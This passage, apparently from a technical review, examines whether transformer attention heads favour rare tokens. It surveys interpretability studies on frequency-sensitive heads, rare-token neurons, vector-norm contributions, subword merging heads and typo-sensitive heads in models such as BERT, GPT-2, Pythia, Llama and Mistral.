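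The presence of frequency information does not explain why a head would learn to use it. *Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyzes mathematically how attention changes as a one-layer transformer learns to predict the next token. It calls a context token "distinct" if every text containing it leads to the same next token, and "common" if those texts lead to several different ones. The paper proves that the scores of distinct tokens rise during training. If there is only one common token, its score falls, and with several common tokens this happens under more complicated conditions.

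This resembles a drift towards rare words, because a frequent word such as "the" appears before almost every next token. But a distinct token need not be rare, and the theory predicts that among distinct tokens, the more frequent ones receive more attention.

As an invented example, take texts that end in "then", where the next word is either "purred" or "barked". Before "purred", the context consists of 60% "the", 30% "cat" and 10% "tabby". "The" also appears before "barked", but "cat" and "tabby" never do. All scores start at zero, so "cat" initially receives three times as much total attention as "tabby", simply because it occurs three times as often. If R is this ratio, and the score of "cat" has risen by z since training began, the theory gives:

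R(z)² − 1 = (R(0)² − 1) · e^(2z)

R² − 1 starts at 8. Once the score of "cat" has risen by 1, R² − 1 is about 59, which makes the ratio about 7.8 to 1. A single occurrence of "cat" now receives 2.6 times as much attention as a single occurrence of "tabby", although "tabby" is rarer and predicts "purred" just as reliably. The process slows sharply before "cat" receives all the attention, so "tabby" still receives some.

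The proofs make the strong assumptions that the model has no position encoding, its input is extremely long, and its output layer learns much faster than its attention layer. They also assume that each next token determines the last token of the context and that training uses plain gradient descent. When Tian and colleagues trained a small model with the optimizer Adam, which is widely used for language models, the learning rate affected which distinct tokens gained attention. In one-layer and three-layer models trained on Wikipedia text, first-layer attention narrowed to fewer tokens and then stopped changing, as the theory predicts, but this does not show that the tokens still receiving attention were rare.

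The theory suggests one way training could produce a preference for rare tokens. Tian and colleagues note that a small dataset can make common tokens look distinct. A word that occurs only a few times has few chances to appear before different next tokens, so a model may mistake it for a reliable clue. This would fit Voita, Sennrich and Titov's suggestion that the rare-words head results from overfitting, but the proofs do not cover translation encoders.

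### A search model that weights words by rarity

Search engines have long given rare words more weight on purpose. The standard formula, BM25, scores a document higher the more often it contains the words of the query, and weights each word by its inverse document frequency. This weight is roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. A word in one of every 10,000 documents has a weight of about 9.2, and a word in half of them has a weight of 0.7. The weight is roughly the negative log of the word's frequency, counted in documents instead of tokens, so adding a multiple of it to an attention score would produce the same kind of power law.

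Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, found that a neural search model had learned something similar. The model is a small BERT-type encoder that processes a query and a document together and calculates a relevance score from a special symbol at the start of the input. The researchers added a query word, or a word with a similar meaning, to a document. They then copied the activity of one head at a time from the run with the extra word into the run without it, and measured how much the score rose. Four heads in layer 10 had the largest direct effect. The table shows how each head's attention from the starting symbol to the query words relates to the rarity of those words.

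| Head | Correlation between attention and rarity | Average rarity, weighted by attention |
|---|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.878 | 2.704 |
| 10.4 | 0.780 | 2.171 |
| 10.7 | 0.798 | 1.983 |
| 10.10 | 0.206 | 1.457 |

Head 10.1 attends mainly to the rarest word in the query. Head 10.10 has the lowest average, and Lu and colleagues describe it as attending mainly to common words. The figures show more clearly that it prefers rare words less strongly than the other heads do. They are weaker evidence that it prefers common words, because its correlation is slightly positive. In two earlier heads, 8.10 and 9.11, all the query words attended to one or two of the rarer ones, with correlations of 0.781 and 0.829.

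The researchers also traced the rarity information to the embeddings. They split the embedding table into components, ordered by how much of the table each accounts for, and found that the first encodes inverse document frequency. Changing this component changed how much importance the model gave to a word, which is stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model uses the information.

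The study therefore comes close to showing the whole mechanism in a trained transformer, from frequency information in the embeddings to heads that attend to rare words and affect the output. But these heads are in late layers, where the simple split into token and position terms no longer applies. The model also learned to rank search results, a task in which rare query words are especially useful. A model trained to generate text may have no comparable reason to develop such heads.

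### Large weights and small values

A head's output depends on the vectors it copies as well as on its weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured both. They took the value vector at position j, multiplied it by the head's part of the output matrix, and called the result f(xⱼ). The contribution of position j to the output at position i is then the length of the weighted vector:

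contribution(i, j) = a(i, j) · ‖f(xⱼ)‖

They applied this to BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Separators, periods and commas received very large attention weights but contributed little, because their vectors were short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled out. The researchers took this as support for an earlier idea that a head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect from other tokens. The weights must sum to 1, and weight placed on a token with a short vector has little effect on the output.

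Kobayashi and colleagues then compared both quantities with word frequency. Rarer words had longer vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but rarity had almost no correlation with the attention weights (0.06). Without special symbols, periods and commas, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.28. BERT therefore gives slightly more weight to rarer words, but the huge weights on a few very common tokens hide this. These figures are averages over all 144 heads, so a head that favors rare words could also go unnoticed if others favor common ones.

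Extending the power law shows how the two measures can differ. If the attention weight is proportional to f^(−a) and the length of the vector is proportional to f^(−b), the contribution is proportional to f^(−(a+b)). A head with a = 0 would give rare and common tokens equal weight, but rare tokens would still contribute more if b were positive. In the last column of the earlier table, where a = −0.5, the most common token receives 90.1% of the attention and the rarest 0.1%, but with b = 0.5 all four tokens would contribute equally.

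Such complete cancellation would require the rarest token's vector to be about 700 times as long as the most common token's. In the BERT head with the most variable lengths, the longest vector was only about 13 times as long as the shortest. Vector length can therefore offset a moderate preference for common tokens, or strengthen a weak preference for rare ones. If translation encoders resemble BERT in this respect, long vectors for rare tokens could also account for the rare-words head's high relevance. Even the weighted length is an incomplete measure, because vectors pointing in opposite directions can cancel.

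Decoder models show a similar pattern. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examined tokens that receive extreme amounts of attention in Llama 2 and other models. These were mostly the first token of the text and tokens with little meaning, such as periods, and their value vectors were unusually short.

An and colleagues trace the pattern to the softmax, whereas Puccetti and colleagues emphasize uneven token frequencies. An's team reports that changing the attention mechanism can remove the outliers, so uneven frequencies are probably not enough to produce them. The two explanations are compatible if the softmax forces heads to put unused attention somewhere and frequency influences which tokens receive it. Frequency cannot be the only influence, because the separator receives very large weights despite being only the 28th most common entry in BERT's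 vocabulary.

Common tokens can also attend differently from other tokens. *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers* (Ji, Jain and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 heads in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, and two in BERT where some tokens distribute their attention noticeably differently from the rest. In RoBERTa, these tokens included "and", colons, periods and the symbols that mark the start and end of a text. They spread their attention more evenly than other tokens in some heads and concentrated it more in others.

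The length of the query vector can cause this, because doubling it doubles every score and concentrates attention on fewer keys. A term that depends only on the query token cannot, because the softmax removes it. Ji and colleagues did not test whether query length is the cause, and they grouped tokens by type without measuring their frequency. Their list therefore identifies heads that treat function words and punctuation differently as queries, but it does not show that any of those heads respond to rarity.

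## Rare tokens in decoder language models: searches for dedicated heads

Any of the mechanisms above could give a decoder a head that favors rare keys, but only measurements on trained decoders can show whether one exists. *No Clustering, No Routing* and *Distributed Specialization* searched GPT-2 and Pythia models for heads dedicated to rare tokens, and both report finding none. The two searches are closely related, since Jing Liu wrote the first paper alone and the second with Haozheng Wang and Yueheng Li. Both looked for heads that supply a particular group of neurons, so their results depend on which neurons are in that group.

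### Rare-token neurons

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) reported that some neurons in a decoder's last feed-forward network have an unusually large effect on predicting infrequent tokens. They called these rare-token neurons, where a neuron is one entry of the network's hidden vector. No attention head comes after these neurons, so heads can affect them only by changing their input.

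To find the neurons, the researchers fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured how much the loss changed (the surprisal of the correct next token):

influence(i) = average of |loss with neuron i fixed − normal loss|

Influence is measured as an absolute value, so a neuron counts as influential whether it helps or harms the prediction. The researchers ranked the neurons by influence. For common tokens, influence fell with rank along a power law. The exponent was about 1.84 in *No Clustering, No Routing*, which implies that the tenth neuron has about 1.4% of the influence of the first. For rare tokens, the top neurons formed a plateau above the power-law curve. This plateau contained about 1% of the neurons in *Distributed Specialization* and the top 15 to 20 neurons in *No Clustering, No Routing*.

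*No Clustering, No Routing* and *Distributed Specialization* both conclude that rare-token neurons are scattered across the layer and do not form a separate module, but they report different modularity scores. Modularity is higher when a network divides into tightly connected groups. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, rare-token neurons scored 0.03 to 0.11 and random neurons 0.04 to 0.09. In *Distributed Specialization*, which measured the connections between neurons differently, rare-token neurons scored 0.27 to 0.39 and random neurons 0.15 to 0.19. Rare-token neurons scored higher in all five models, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

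### Which tokens counted as rare

The appendix of *No Clustering, No Routing* defines a rare token as one with fewer than 100 occurrences in OpenWebText and a common token as one with more than 10,000. Liu paired each rare token with a common one that had the same part of speech, differed in length by at most one character, and appeared in the same part of the sentence (beginning, middle or end). Where possible, the two also had the same grammatical role. This matching makes it less likely that a difference between rare and common tokens is due to something other than rarity, such as a difference between nouns and prepositions. For each pair, Liu sampled 20 contexts from news, literature and technical writing.

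In the main text, Liu describes another division, which splits 25,088 tokens of web text at the median frequency. The paper does not make clear which definition each result uses, and the choice could matter a lot. If the median is taken over running text, Zipf's law puts it at about the 170th most common token in GPT-2's vocabulary, so many ordinary words would count as rare.

*Distributed Specialization* uses a third definition of a rare token. Liu, Wang and Li first removed all tokens below the "elbow" of the frequency distribution, where the curve bends sharply, because those tokens behaved erratically in their experiments. They then called a token rare if its frequency was below the 15th percentile of the rest, and they report similar results with other percentiles. This is a sensible way to study ordinary rare words, but it excludes the tokens most likely to provoke an unusual response,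 whose behavior Liu, Wang and Li describe as an open question.

### Similar attention for rare and common tokens

Both papers report the same comparison of attention patterns. The patterns for rare and common tokens had an average correlation of 0.89, with a spread of 0.07. Attention was about equally concentrated, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.34 for rare tokens and 0.32 for common ones (p = 0.43). The Gini coefficient is 0 when a head spreads its attention evenly and approaches 1 when all of it goes to one token. These figures agree to the second decimal even though the papers define rare tokens differently and list different models. The figures probably come from a single measurement and should count as one result.

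A high average correlation is weak evidence that no head is exceptional. The last two layers of GPT-2 XL contain 50 heads. If 49 of them had a correlation of 0.90 and one had a correlation of 0.40, the mean would be 0.89 and the standard deviation 0.07, as reported. The papers also give no baseline, such as the correlation between two sets of common tokens. Heads tend to attend more to the first token and recent tokens whatever the text, and this alone would make most pairs of attention patterns similar.

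The concentration result has similar problems. A difference of 0.02 with a p-value of 0.43 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.07, so a modest difference remains possible. More importantly, the Gini coefficient does not measure which tokens receive the attention. A head that puts 70% of its attention on the rarest word can have the same coefficient as one that puts 70% on the previous word.

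It is also unclear what "attention for a rare token" means in these comparisons. The researchers identified the neurons by their effect on predicting rare tokens, so "rare" describes the target token. If the attention comparison uses the same definition, similar patterns are expected, because a decoder computes its attention before the target is in the input. If the comparison used rare tokens that were already in the input, it measured attention from those tokens as queries. Neither version measures how much attention rare tokens receive as keys, which is what distinguished the rare-words head in translation encoders.

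### One head compared with a whole layer

In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu tested whether the rare-token neurons depend on particular heads by ablating one head or all the heads in a layer and measuring the change in the neurons' activation. The effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the change divided by the standard deviation.

| Removed component | Pythia-410M: change | Effect size | GPT-2 XL: change | Effect size |
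|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most influential head | −7.8% | 0.29 | −8.2% | 0.31 |
| Random head | −7.1% | 0.26 | −7.4% | 0.28 |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | 1.74 | −45.3% | 1.82 |
| Non-attention component | −1.3% | 0.05 | −1.1% | 0.04 |

*Distributed Specialization* reports effects of 0.28 to 0.34 for single heads, 0.32 to 0.37 for random heads, and −0.45 to −0.50 for whole layers. The single-head and whole-layer figures are probably on different scales. If they were on the same scale, one head would have about two thirds of the effect of a whole layer, which would not be small. The paper defines its measure as a ratio of vector lengths, which cannot be negative, and its text calls the single-head figures "effect sizes" and the whole-layer figures percentages. In the table above, which gives both units, an effect size of about 0.3 corresponds to a change of about 8%. A conference abstract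 of *Distributed Specialization* likewise gives 7–8% for one head and 42–45% for a layer.

Even on this reading, one head accounts for almost a fifth of its layer's effect. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads per layer, so if their effects were equal and added up, removing one would change the activation by about 1.8%. Removing a random head changed it by 7.4%. The heads' effects must therefore overlap or partly cancel, so removing one at a time gives an unreliable estimate of how much the neurons depend on that head.

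The better argument against a dedicated head is that the most influential head had hardly more effect than a random one. But in all five models in *Distributed Specialization*, the random head had a larger effect than the head chosen for its influence, which should not happen if the researchers chose that head by the same measure on the same data. Neither paper compares how removing a head affects rare tokens with how it affects common ones, although that comparison would reveal a head dedicated to rare tokens most clearly.

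Another difficulty is that Liu removed heads in layers 20 to 30, a range that covers the last few of Pythia-410M's 24 layers but falls in the middle of GPT-2 XL's 48. The ablation formula also sets a head's scores to zero before the softmax. Taken literally, this would make the head attend equally to all available positions instead of switching it off.

### What the null result leaves open

These experiments give some evidence against a single late head supplying most of the input to the rare-token neurons, since such a head should have stood out in the ablations. But two or more heads could supply this input together and compensate when one is removed, and *No Clustering, No Routing* acknowledges that ablation can miss this kind of redundancy. It also describes its findings as correlational.

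*Distributed Specialization* examined attention only in the last two layers, so its results do not exclude a decoder head like the one in the translation encoders, which was in the first layer and attended to rare tokens as keys. Stoehr and colleagues found a head in a small decoder that tends to attend more to rarer tokens, but it is in a low layer, so the null result conflicts with their finding less than it seems to.

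### Different circuits, the same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) independently tested every layer of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They looked for circuits, which are sets of connections between heads and feed-forward networks that are enough to perform a task. The task was to copy a sequence by predicting "D" after "A B C D", some other tokens and then "A B C" again.

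The researchers sorted Pythia's vocabulary into four bands by frequency in its training text and added a control condition with tokens sampled in proportion to their frequency. They then used an automated method to find circuits by removing connections that had little effect on the output. Three runs per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

Circuits for rare tokens were consistently larger, so Bayat Makou's team tested each circuit on all the frequency bands to see whether rare tokens used extra machinery. Connections found in only one band's circuit generally helped on the other bands too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also showed that they were interchangeable. Repeated runs on the same band produced different circuits as well, so much of the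 apparent specialization, which the paper calls "phantom specialization", came from the search method.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' null result is more convincing because their method detected a real difference elsewhere. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed in six of them that the rules relied on different components, and found that the method picked up the difference. In the copying experiment, however, an advantage for a band's own circuit had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model, for them to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also did not test for specialization at particular token positions or inside a single component. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

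The design makes it especially hard to detect a head that favors rare keys, because each band contains tokens of roughly similar frequency. If every key in a prompt is about equally rare, such a head raises all their scores by about the same amount, and the softmax removes the increase. The preference would change the attention weights only if a prompt mixed rare and common tokens. The study is therefore good evidence against a separate copying mechanism for rare tokens, but a weak test for a head that picks the rarest word from a mixed sentence.

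### Which words receive attention in 67 models

Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured attention to keys in ordinary text. They did not search for a rare-words head, but they did test how well word frequency predicts the attention that words receive. Their "per-token marginal attention" combines all heads and all attending positions:

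A(j) = (1/Z) Σₕ Σᵢ aₕ(i, j) · ‖fₕ(xⱼ)‖

The formula multiplies the attention weight by the length of the copied vector, which is the contribution measure of Kobayashi and colleagues, and sums the results over every head h and attending position i. Dividing by Z makes the values for a document sum to 1.

In a decoder, this total depends heavily on position. If every position in a 2,000-token text spread its attention evenly over itself and all earlier positions, the 20th token would receive about 6.7 times as much attention as the 1,000th, just because more positions can attend to it. To correct for this, Maiorca and colleagues ranked the values in each document, divided the document into 50 equal stretches, and subtracted each stretch's average. The result shows whether a token receives more attention than others nearby.

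The correction is imperfect within a stretch. In the example's first stretch of 40 tokens, the first token receives about twice as much attention as the 40th. The remaining difference is much smaller in later stretches.

The researchers applied the measure to 67 decoder language models from 38 families and 850 documents from 17 kinds of text. The models have different tokenizers, so the researchers assigned each token's value to all its characters before comparing models. After the position correction, each model's profile had an average rank correlation of 0.87 with the average profile of the other models. The correlation between pairs of individual models was lower, at 0.76. The correlation with the profile of a different document was 0.02, so leftover position effects, which would recur in every document, cannot explain the agreement. Punctuation does not explain it either, since removing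 punctuation raised the agreement slightly.

Agreement among the Pythia models fell as the text lost its structure. Using a version of the measure that ignores the length of the copied vectors, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on text with shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. Shuffling doesn't change how often each word appears, so the drop to 0.72 suggests that models agree partly because of grammar and context. The 0.60 on random tokens suggests that properties of individual tokens, possibly including frequency, also matter. The texts in the three conditions differed in length, and the researchers regard the size of the drop from shuffled words to random tokens as provisional.

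They then tried to predict the shared profile from five groups of word properties, using 550 documents of English prose. Each group could contain several measurements. The word frequency group, for example, included counts from an outside source and from the documents themselves, and the local predictability group included surprisal.

| Group of properties | Rank as a predictor on its own | Loss of accuracy when left out |
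|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 1 | Among the largest |
| Surface form, such as length and capital letters | 2 | Little |
| Local predictability | 3 | Among the largest |
| Word frequency | 4 | Little |
| Position in the document | No predictive value | None |

Position has no predictive value because the researchers had already removed its effect. Frequency predicts part of the profile, but leaving it out lowers accuracy only slightly, so the other groups also provide most of the information it contributes. This makes sense because rare words are often long, and many are nouns or names. Local predictability ranks below surface form on its own but contributes more information that the other groups lack. These scores measure only accuracy, so they do not show whether rare words receive more attention or less.

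A linear prediction from all five groups of properties had a correlation of 0.52 with the profile, compared with 0.88 for a typical model's own attention. Much of what the models' attention has in common therefore depends on something other than these properties, or on combinations of them that a linear prediction misses.

The profile's development during training is another reason to doubt that it mainly reflects frequency. Momen and Zarrieß found that the smallest Pythia model's surprisal values closely follow word frequency after only 128 training steps. If the attention profile did the same, Pythia-410M's profile should have begun to agree with those of other models early in training. Instead, Maiorca and colleagues found that its agreement with four fully trained models stayed near zero until Pythia-410M predicted text better than a bigram model, which uses only the preceding token.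 Agreement then rose quickly and ended at 0.84. This result comes from one training run and 60 short passages.

### Why a sum over heads cannot identify a head

Even if the profile had shown that rare words receive extra attention, it could not have shown which heads were responsible. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one of the models in the study, has 336 heads. In a text of 1,000 tokens, each head might normally give a particular rare word 0.1% of its attention. If one head instead gives the word all its attention and the other 335 stay the same, the total is 1.335, ignoring the length of the copied vectors. If all 336 heads give it 0.4%, the total is 1.344. The two profiles would be almost identical, although only the first case has a specialized head.

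Summing attention across heads can also hide specialization completely. If one head gives 80% of its attention to a rare word and 20% to a common word, and another does the reverse, the two words receive the same total as they would from two heads that split their attention equally.

Maiorca and colleagues also summed the contributions over tokens to measure each head's overall contribution. The resulting profile was stable within a model, with a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents, but differed between architectures, with a correlation of 0.37. The profile shows which heads are active but not which words they attend to, so a search for rare-word heads would have to compare each head's attention to individual tokens with the frequency of those tokens.

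The shared profile may not depend on attention. The researchers measured how strongly each input token affects the outputs of four Mamba models, which have no attention heads. These effects correlated with the transformers' attention profile at 0.42 to 0.47. The same measurement on Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has attention heads, gave 0.50. Some words seem to matter more for prediction regardless of how a model passes information along.

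### Where the heads of Mistral-7B attend

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) separately measured all 1,024 attention heads of Mistral-7B, a decoder with about 7 billion parameters, on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. The paper sorts each head's attention by the location and type of the key. About 60% of all attention went to sinks, and the table shows how the rest was distributed.

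| Where the attention went | Share of non-sink attention |
|---|---|
| The current token and the 16 before it | 39.8% |
| Tokens 17 to 64 positions back | 12.7% |
| Content words at least 65 positions back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation at least 65 positions back | 17.3% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting and matching quotes or brackets | 5.8% |
| Targets of induction and copying | 5.9% |

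None of these categories depends on token frequency, so the census cannot confirm or rule out a rare-words head. For 490 heads, the largest category was distant content words, which would include many rare words but also covers ordinary nouns and verbs over most of the passage. Few heads specialized in any one category. In the median head, the largest category received 23% of the non-sink attention.

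The census's closest comparison by frequency is between distant content words and distant function words, which are usually more common. Their shares are almost equal, but without knowing how many tokens of each type were available, we can't tell whether the heads preferred either type. The heads that attended most to distant function words were mainly in the first layer, where the translation encoders also had their rare-words head.

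The definition of a sink could also hide a strong preference for rare words. Oskin counted the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions and line breaks as sinks, along with any key that received more than 5% of the attention in its passage. A rare name that drew that much attention would be excluded from the analysis as a sink.

Oskin also identified a group of heads, mostly in layers 15 to 22, that attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token. The word that followed that occurrence predicted the model's output better than the word that followed the most recent one, so these heads seem to select an occurrence by its content. Oskin did not ablate any heads, so it is unknown how much the model depends on this group.

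Heads that respond to repetition can easily look as if they respond to rarity. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to earlier occurrences of the current word, and a passage has mentioned "Kovacs" once and "said" 20 times. When "Kovacs" appears again, its single earlier occurrence receives 60% of the attention, while each earlier "said" receives an average of 3% when that word reappears. The rare name gets 20 times as much attention per occurrence, even though the head follows the same rule for both words.

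## Words split into pieces and misspelled words

Tokenizers split most rare words, so a rare word can reach the model as a sequence of fairly common tokens. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", and "iens" is also the end of "Aliens". Misspellings often lead to similar splits. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", a single token that may become "you" and "neg" when someone types "youneg". "Youneg" is much rarer than "young", but its first piece is one of the most common words in English.

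A head that favors rare tokens can therefore miss rare words. Suppose a head's attention follows the power law described earlier, with a = 0.5. A word that has its own vocabulary entry and makes up one in 100,000 tokens receives a relative weight of about 316. A much rarer word splits into two pieces that each make up one in 20,000 tokens, and each piece receives a weight of about 141. Together, the two pieces still get less attention than the more common word.

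To respond to unfamiliar words, a head would need another clue, such as several tokens in a row belonging to one word. Researchers have found heads that help combine such pieces, a process they call detokenization.

### How "sap" and "iens" come together

In a decoder, the position of "sap" cannot attend to "iens", which comes later, so the model has to combine the two pieces at the position of "iens". Kamoda and colleagues examined how the first layer of the smallest GPT-2 model could do this. For each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, they calculated the part of the attention score that compares it with "iens" as the attending token. "sap" scored highest in heads 4 and 7, and "Al" scored second highest in head 7.

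Head 7 gives nearby tokens higher scores, so the score for "sap" rises further when it comes right before "iens". The head therefore attends to "sap" and copies information from it to the position of "iens".

The researchers ranked the 12 heads by how consistently each one gives high scores to tokens that often come before the attending token in OpenWebText. They measured this with AUROC, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one, and averaged it over all attending tokens. Head 7 came first with 0.88, followed by head 11 with 0.81 and head 6 with 0.79. Head 1 had an AUROC of only 0.40. It gives its highest scores to copies of the current token, which rarely help to complete a word.

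This measure counts every occurrence of a pair in the text, so a pair that appears 10,000 times affects the result far more than one that appears twice. A high AUROC can therefore mostly reflect how well a head matches common pairs, and it is weak evidence of how the head treats the pieces of rare words. A head that simply gave common tokens high scores could also get an AUROC above 0.5, since common tokens come before most other tokens.

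Head 7 does not seem to distinguish pieces of words from whole words either. When "Jackson" is the attending token, the head gives its highest scores to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". It seems to respond to tokens that often occur together, whether they form a word or a name.

Kamoda and colleagues also point out that a model should not join every token to the one before it, because a token that is already a complete word may not need joining. Their analysis does not explain how the model switches this process off in such cases.

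### Heads that act on the later pieces of a word

*Adaptively Sparse Transformers* contains the earliest report of a head that joins word pieces, in an English–German translation model. The head usually attends to the current token, but when a word is split into several pieces, it often spreads its attention over two or three of them.

The researchers gave each head a score based on the largest share of attention that any piece of a word gives to the word's other pieces. Two heads in their model scored 88.5% and 89.8%, while no head in an ordinary softmax model scored above 80%. However, the score also includes single-token words, for which it measures the attention the token gives itself. If 80% of the words in a text were unsplit, a head that only attended to the current token would score 80% without connecting any pieces of a word.

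Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, looked for similar heads in Llama 2-7B, a decoder with about 7 billion parameters. Instead of attention weights, they measured influence, meaning how much the information that a head copies from one position contributes to the vector at another. They called a head a subword merging head if it met two conditions:

- In at least 70% of cases, the later pieces of a word take more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word.
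- In at least 70% of cases, the head has almost no influence (0.005% or less) on the first piece of a word.

They also excluded previous-token heads, which get more than half of their influence from the previous token in at least 70% of cases. In a two-piece word, both previous-token heads and merging heads connect the second piece to the first. The two kinds differ at the start of the next word, where a previous-token head still attends to the previous token and a merging head has almost no effect.

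Using 1,000 sentences of web text, Ferrando and Voita found merging heads in the lower layers, each among the most important heads in its layer. These heads mattered only for later pieces of a word, so Llama 2-7B has heads with the kind of switch that Kamoda and colleagues could not explain in GPT-2. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* later described such heads as attending "exclusively" to earlier pieces of the same word, which is stricter than the original definition.

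The switch doesn't require information about rarity. In most current vocabularies, a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it, so a token without a leading space is likely to continue a word. A head could use this difference in the same way for common and rare words.

### From two pieces to one word

A model can join a word's pieces without recognizing the word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) showed in *From Tokens to Words* that researchers can recover a whole word from the vector at its last piece in the early to middle layers. They proposed that attention first gathers the pieces and the feed-forward network then retrieves the word.

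Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this account by intervening in Llama 2-7B. They artificially split words that have their own token and compared the model's vector for the split word with its vector for the whole word, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Near the end of the network, the similarity was 0.91 for "poor" (split into "po" and "or") but only 0.48 for "error" (split into "err" and "or").

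Because both words end in "or", any difference between the two runs at that position must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied one layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word, in this case "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, copying the output of the second layer closed 53% of the gap, the most for any single component. Copying it from an unrelated word closed only 8%.

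With the copied output, the model's most likely next token also matched the prediction for the whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Among the successful splits, the match rate was 60.4%.

Three of the layer's 32 heads accounted for most of the effect. Copying their outputs together closed 39% of the gap, although the strongest closed only 17% on its own. Nearly all of this came from the value vectors, and copying the queries, keys or attention patterns instead changed almost nothing. The heads probably attend to the first piece in much the same way in both runs but copy different content from it, so studying attention weights alone would not reveal what separates success from failure.

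The second stage depends on the feed-forward network. The researchers showed this with pairs such as "folder" and "food", which share the first piece "fo". Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the feed-forward network in the same layer closed 53%. The attention heads therefore supply information about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece.

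Words split into more pieces need more layers. Two-piece words were 80% of the way to the successful result by the third layer, and six-piece words by the seventh. The middle pieces pass on some of the information. When Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at all the middle positions with those from a failed run, the similarity to the whole word fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

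They found the same two stages in all 12 decoder models they tested, but the depth depended on how the model encodes position. For two-piece words, six models with rotary encoding reached the 80% mark within the first four layers. Five models with learned position vectors, including two larger versions of GPT-2, took six to eleven layers. In the two GPT-2 models, only 2.3% of the gap had closed after two layers. If the smallest GPT-2 works similarly, the first-layer heads that Kamoda and colleagues ranked may do only a small part of the joining.

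### Familiar words in unfamiliar pieces

Busigin and Pinter also tested whether the second layer's attention does the same for ordinary pairs of words. They compared sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", using a measure that also works for split words. Copying the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for word pairs and 50.8% for split words. The layer therefore passes information between ordinary words too, but the effect is about eight times as large for pieces of one word.

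This difference could arise because the pieces belong to one word or because their sequence is unusual. A standard tokenizer turns "poor" into a single token, so the word would hardly ever have appeared as "po" plus "or" during training. "The cat", by contrast, is both a pair of separate words and a common sequence. Testing words that the tokenizer normally splits could distinguish the two explanations, but the experiment needs a single-token version of each word, which excludes most rare words, technical terms and names.

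Ferrando and Voita found their merging heads in ordinary text, on words in the model's normal tokenization, so these heads can act without an unusual sequence of pieces.

Where a word is split can also affect how well the model recognizes it. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the predictions closely matched those for the whole word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". The word was the same in both cases, so its frequency cannot explain the difference.

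### Scrambled letters

Misspellings are harder than clean splits because some of the letters are wrong or out of order. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) scrambled the inner letters of words that have at least ten letters and normally form a single token, turning "relationship" into "relatinioshp". They tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Like Busigin and Pinter, they compared the vector at the scrambled word's last piece with the vector for the intact word.

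When the researchers scrambled a quarter of the inner letters, the two vectors were almost identical in the final layer. When they scrambled all of them, the similarity reached only about 0.5. Replacing the surrounding words with underscores made little difference. In the largest model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words fell again in the later layers. The researchers suggest that the model had begun to treat them as unrelated words.

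Wei and colleagues also report that certain heads specialize in word form, meaning a word's spelling rather than its context. As words became more scrambled, the models gave more attention to word form and more of these heads became active, but the heads' locations in the network changed little. Tokenization could explain part of the increase, because a heavily scrambled word may split into more tokens, which would give the heads more positions within the word to attend to.

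### How Tsuji and colleagues identified typo heads

Tsuji and colleagues looked for heads and neurons that behave differently on misspelled text. They tested three Gemma 2 models, three Llama 3 models and four Qwen 2.5 models, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The models were given definitions from WordNet, a lexical database, and had to name the word defined, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". For each model, the researchers kept only definitions that it answered correctly, 1,000 for the Llama models and 5,000 for the others.

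They then made two altered versions of each definition. In the misspelled version, they inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, as in "a youneg swan". Since this often produces more tokens, the control version has the correct spelling but the same number of tokens as the misspelled one, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung".

To find typo heads, they measured how far each head's attention was from an even spread over the available tokens. The score is 0 for perfectly even attention and 1 if all of it goes to one token. Each head's response to misspellings was then:

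response = score(misspelled) − max[score(clean), score(split)]

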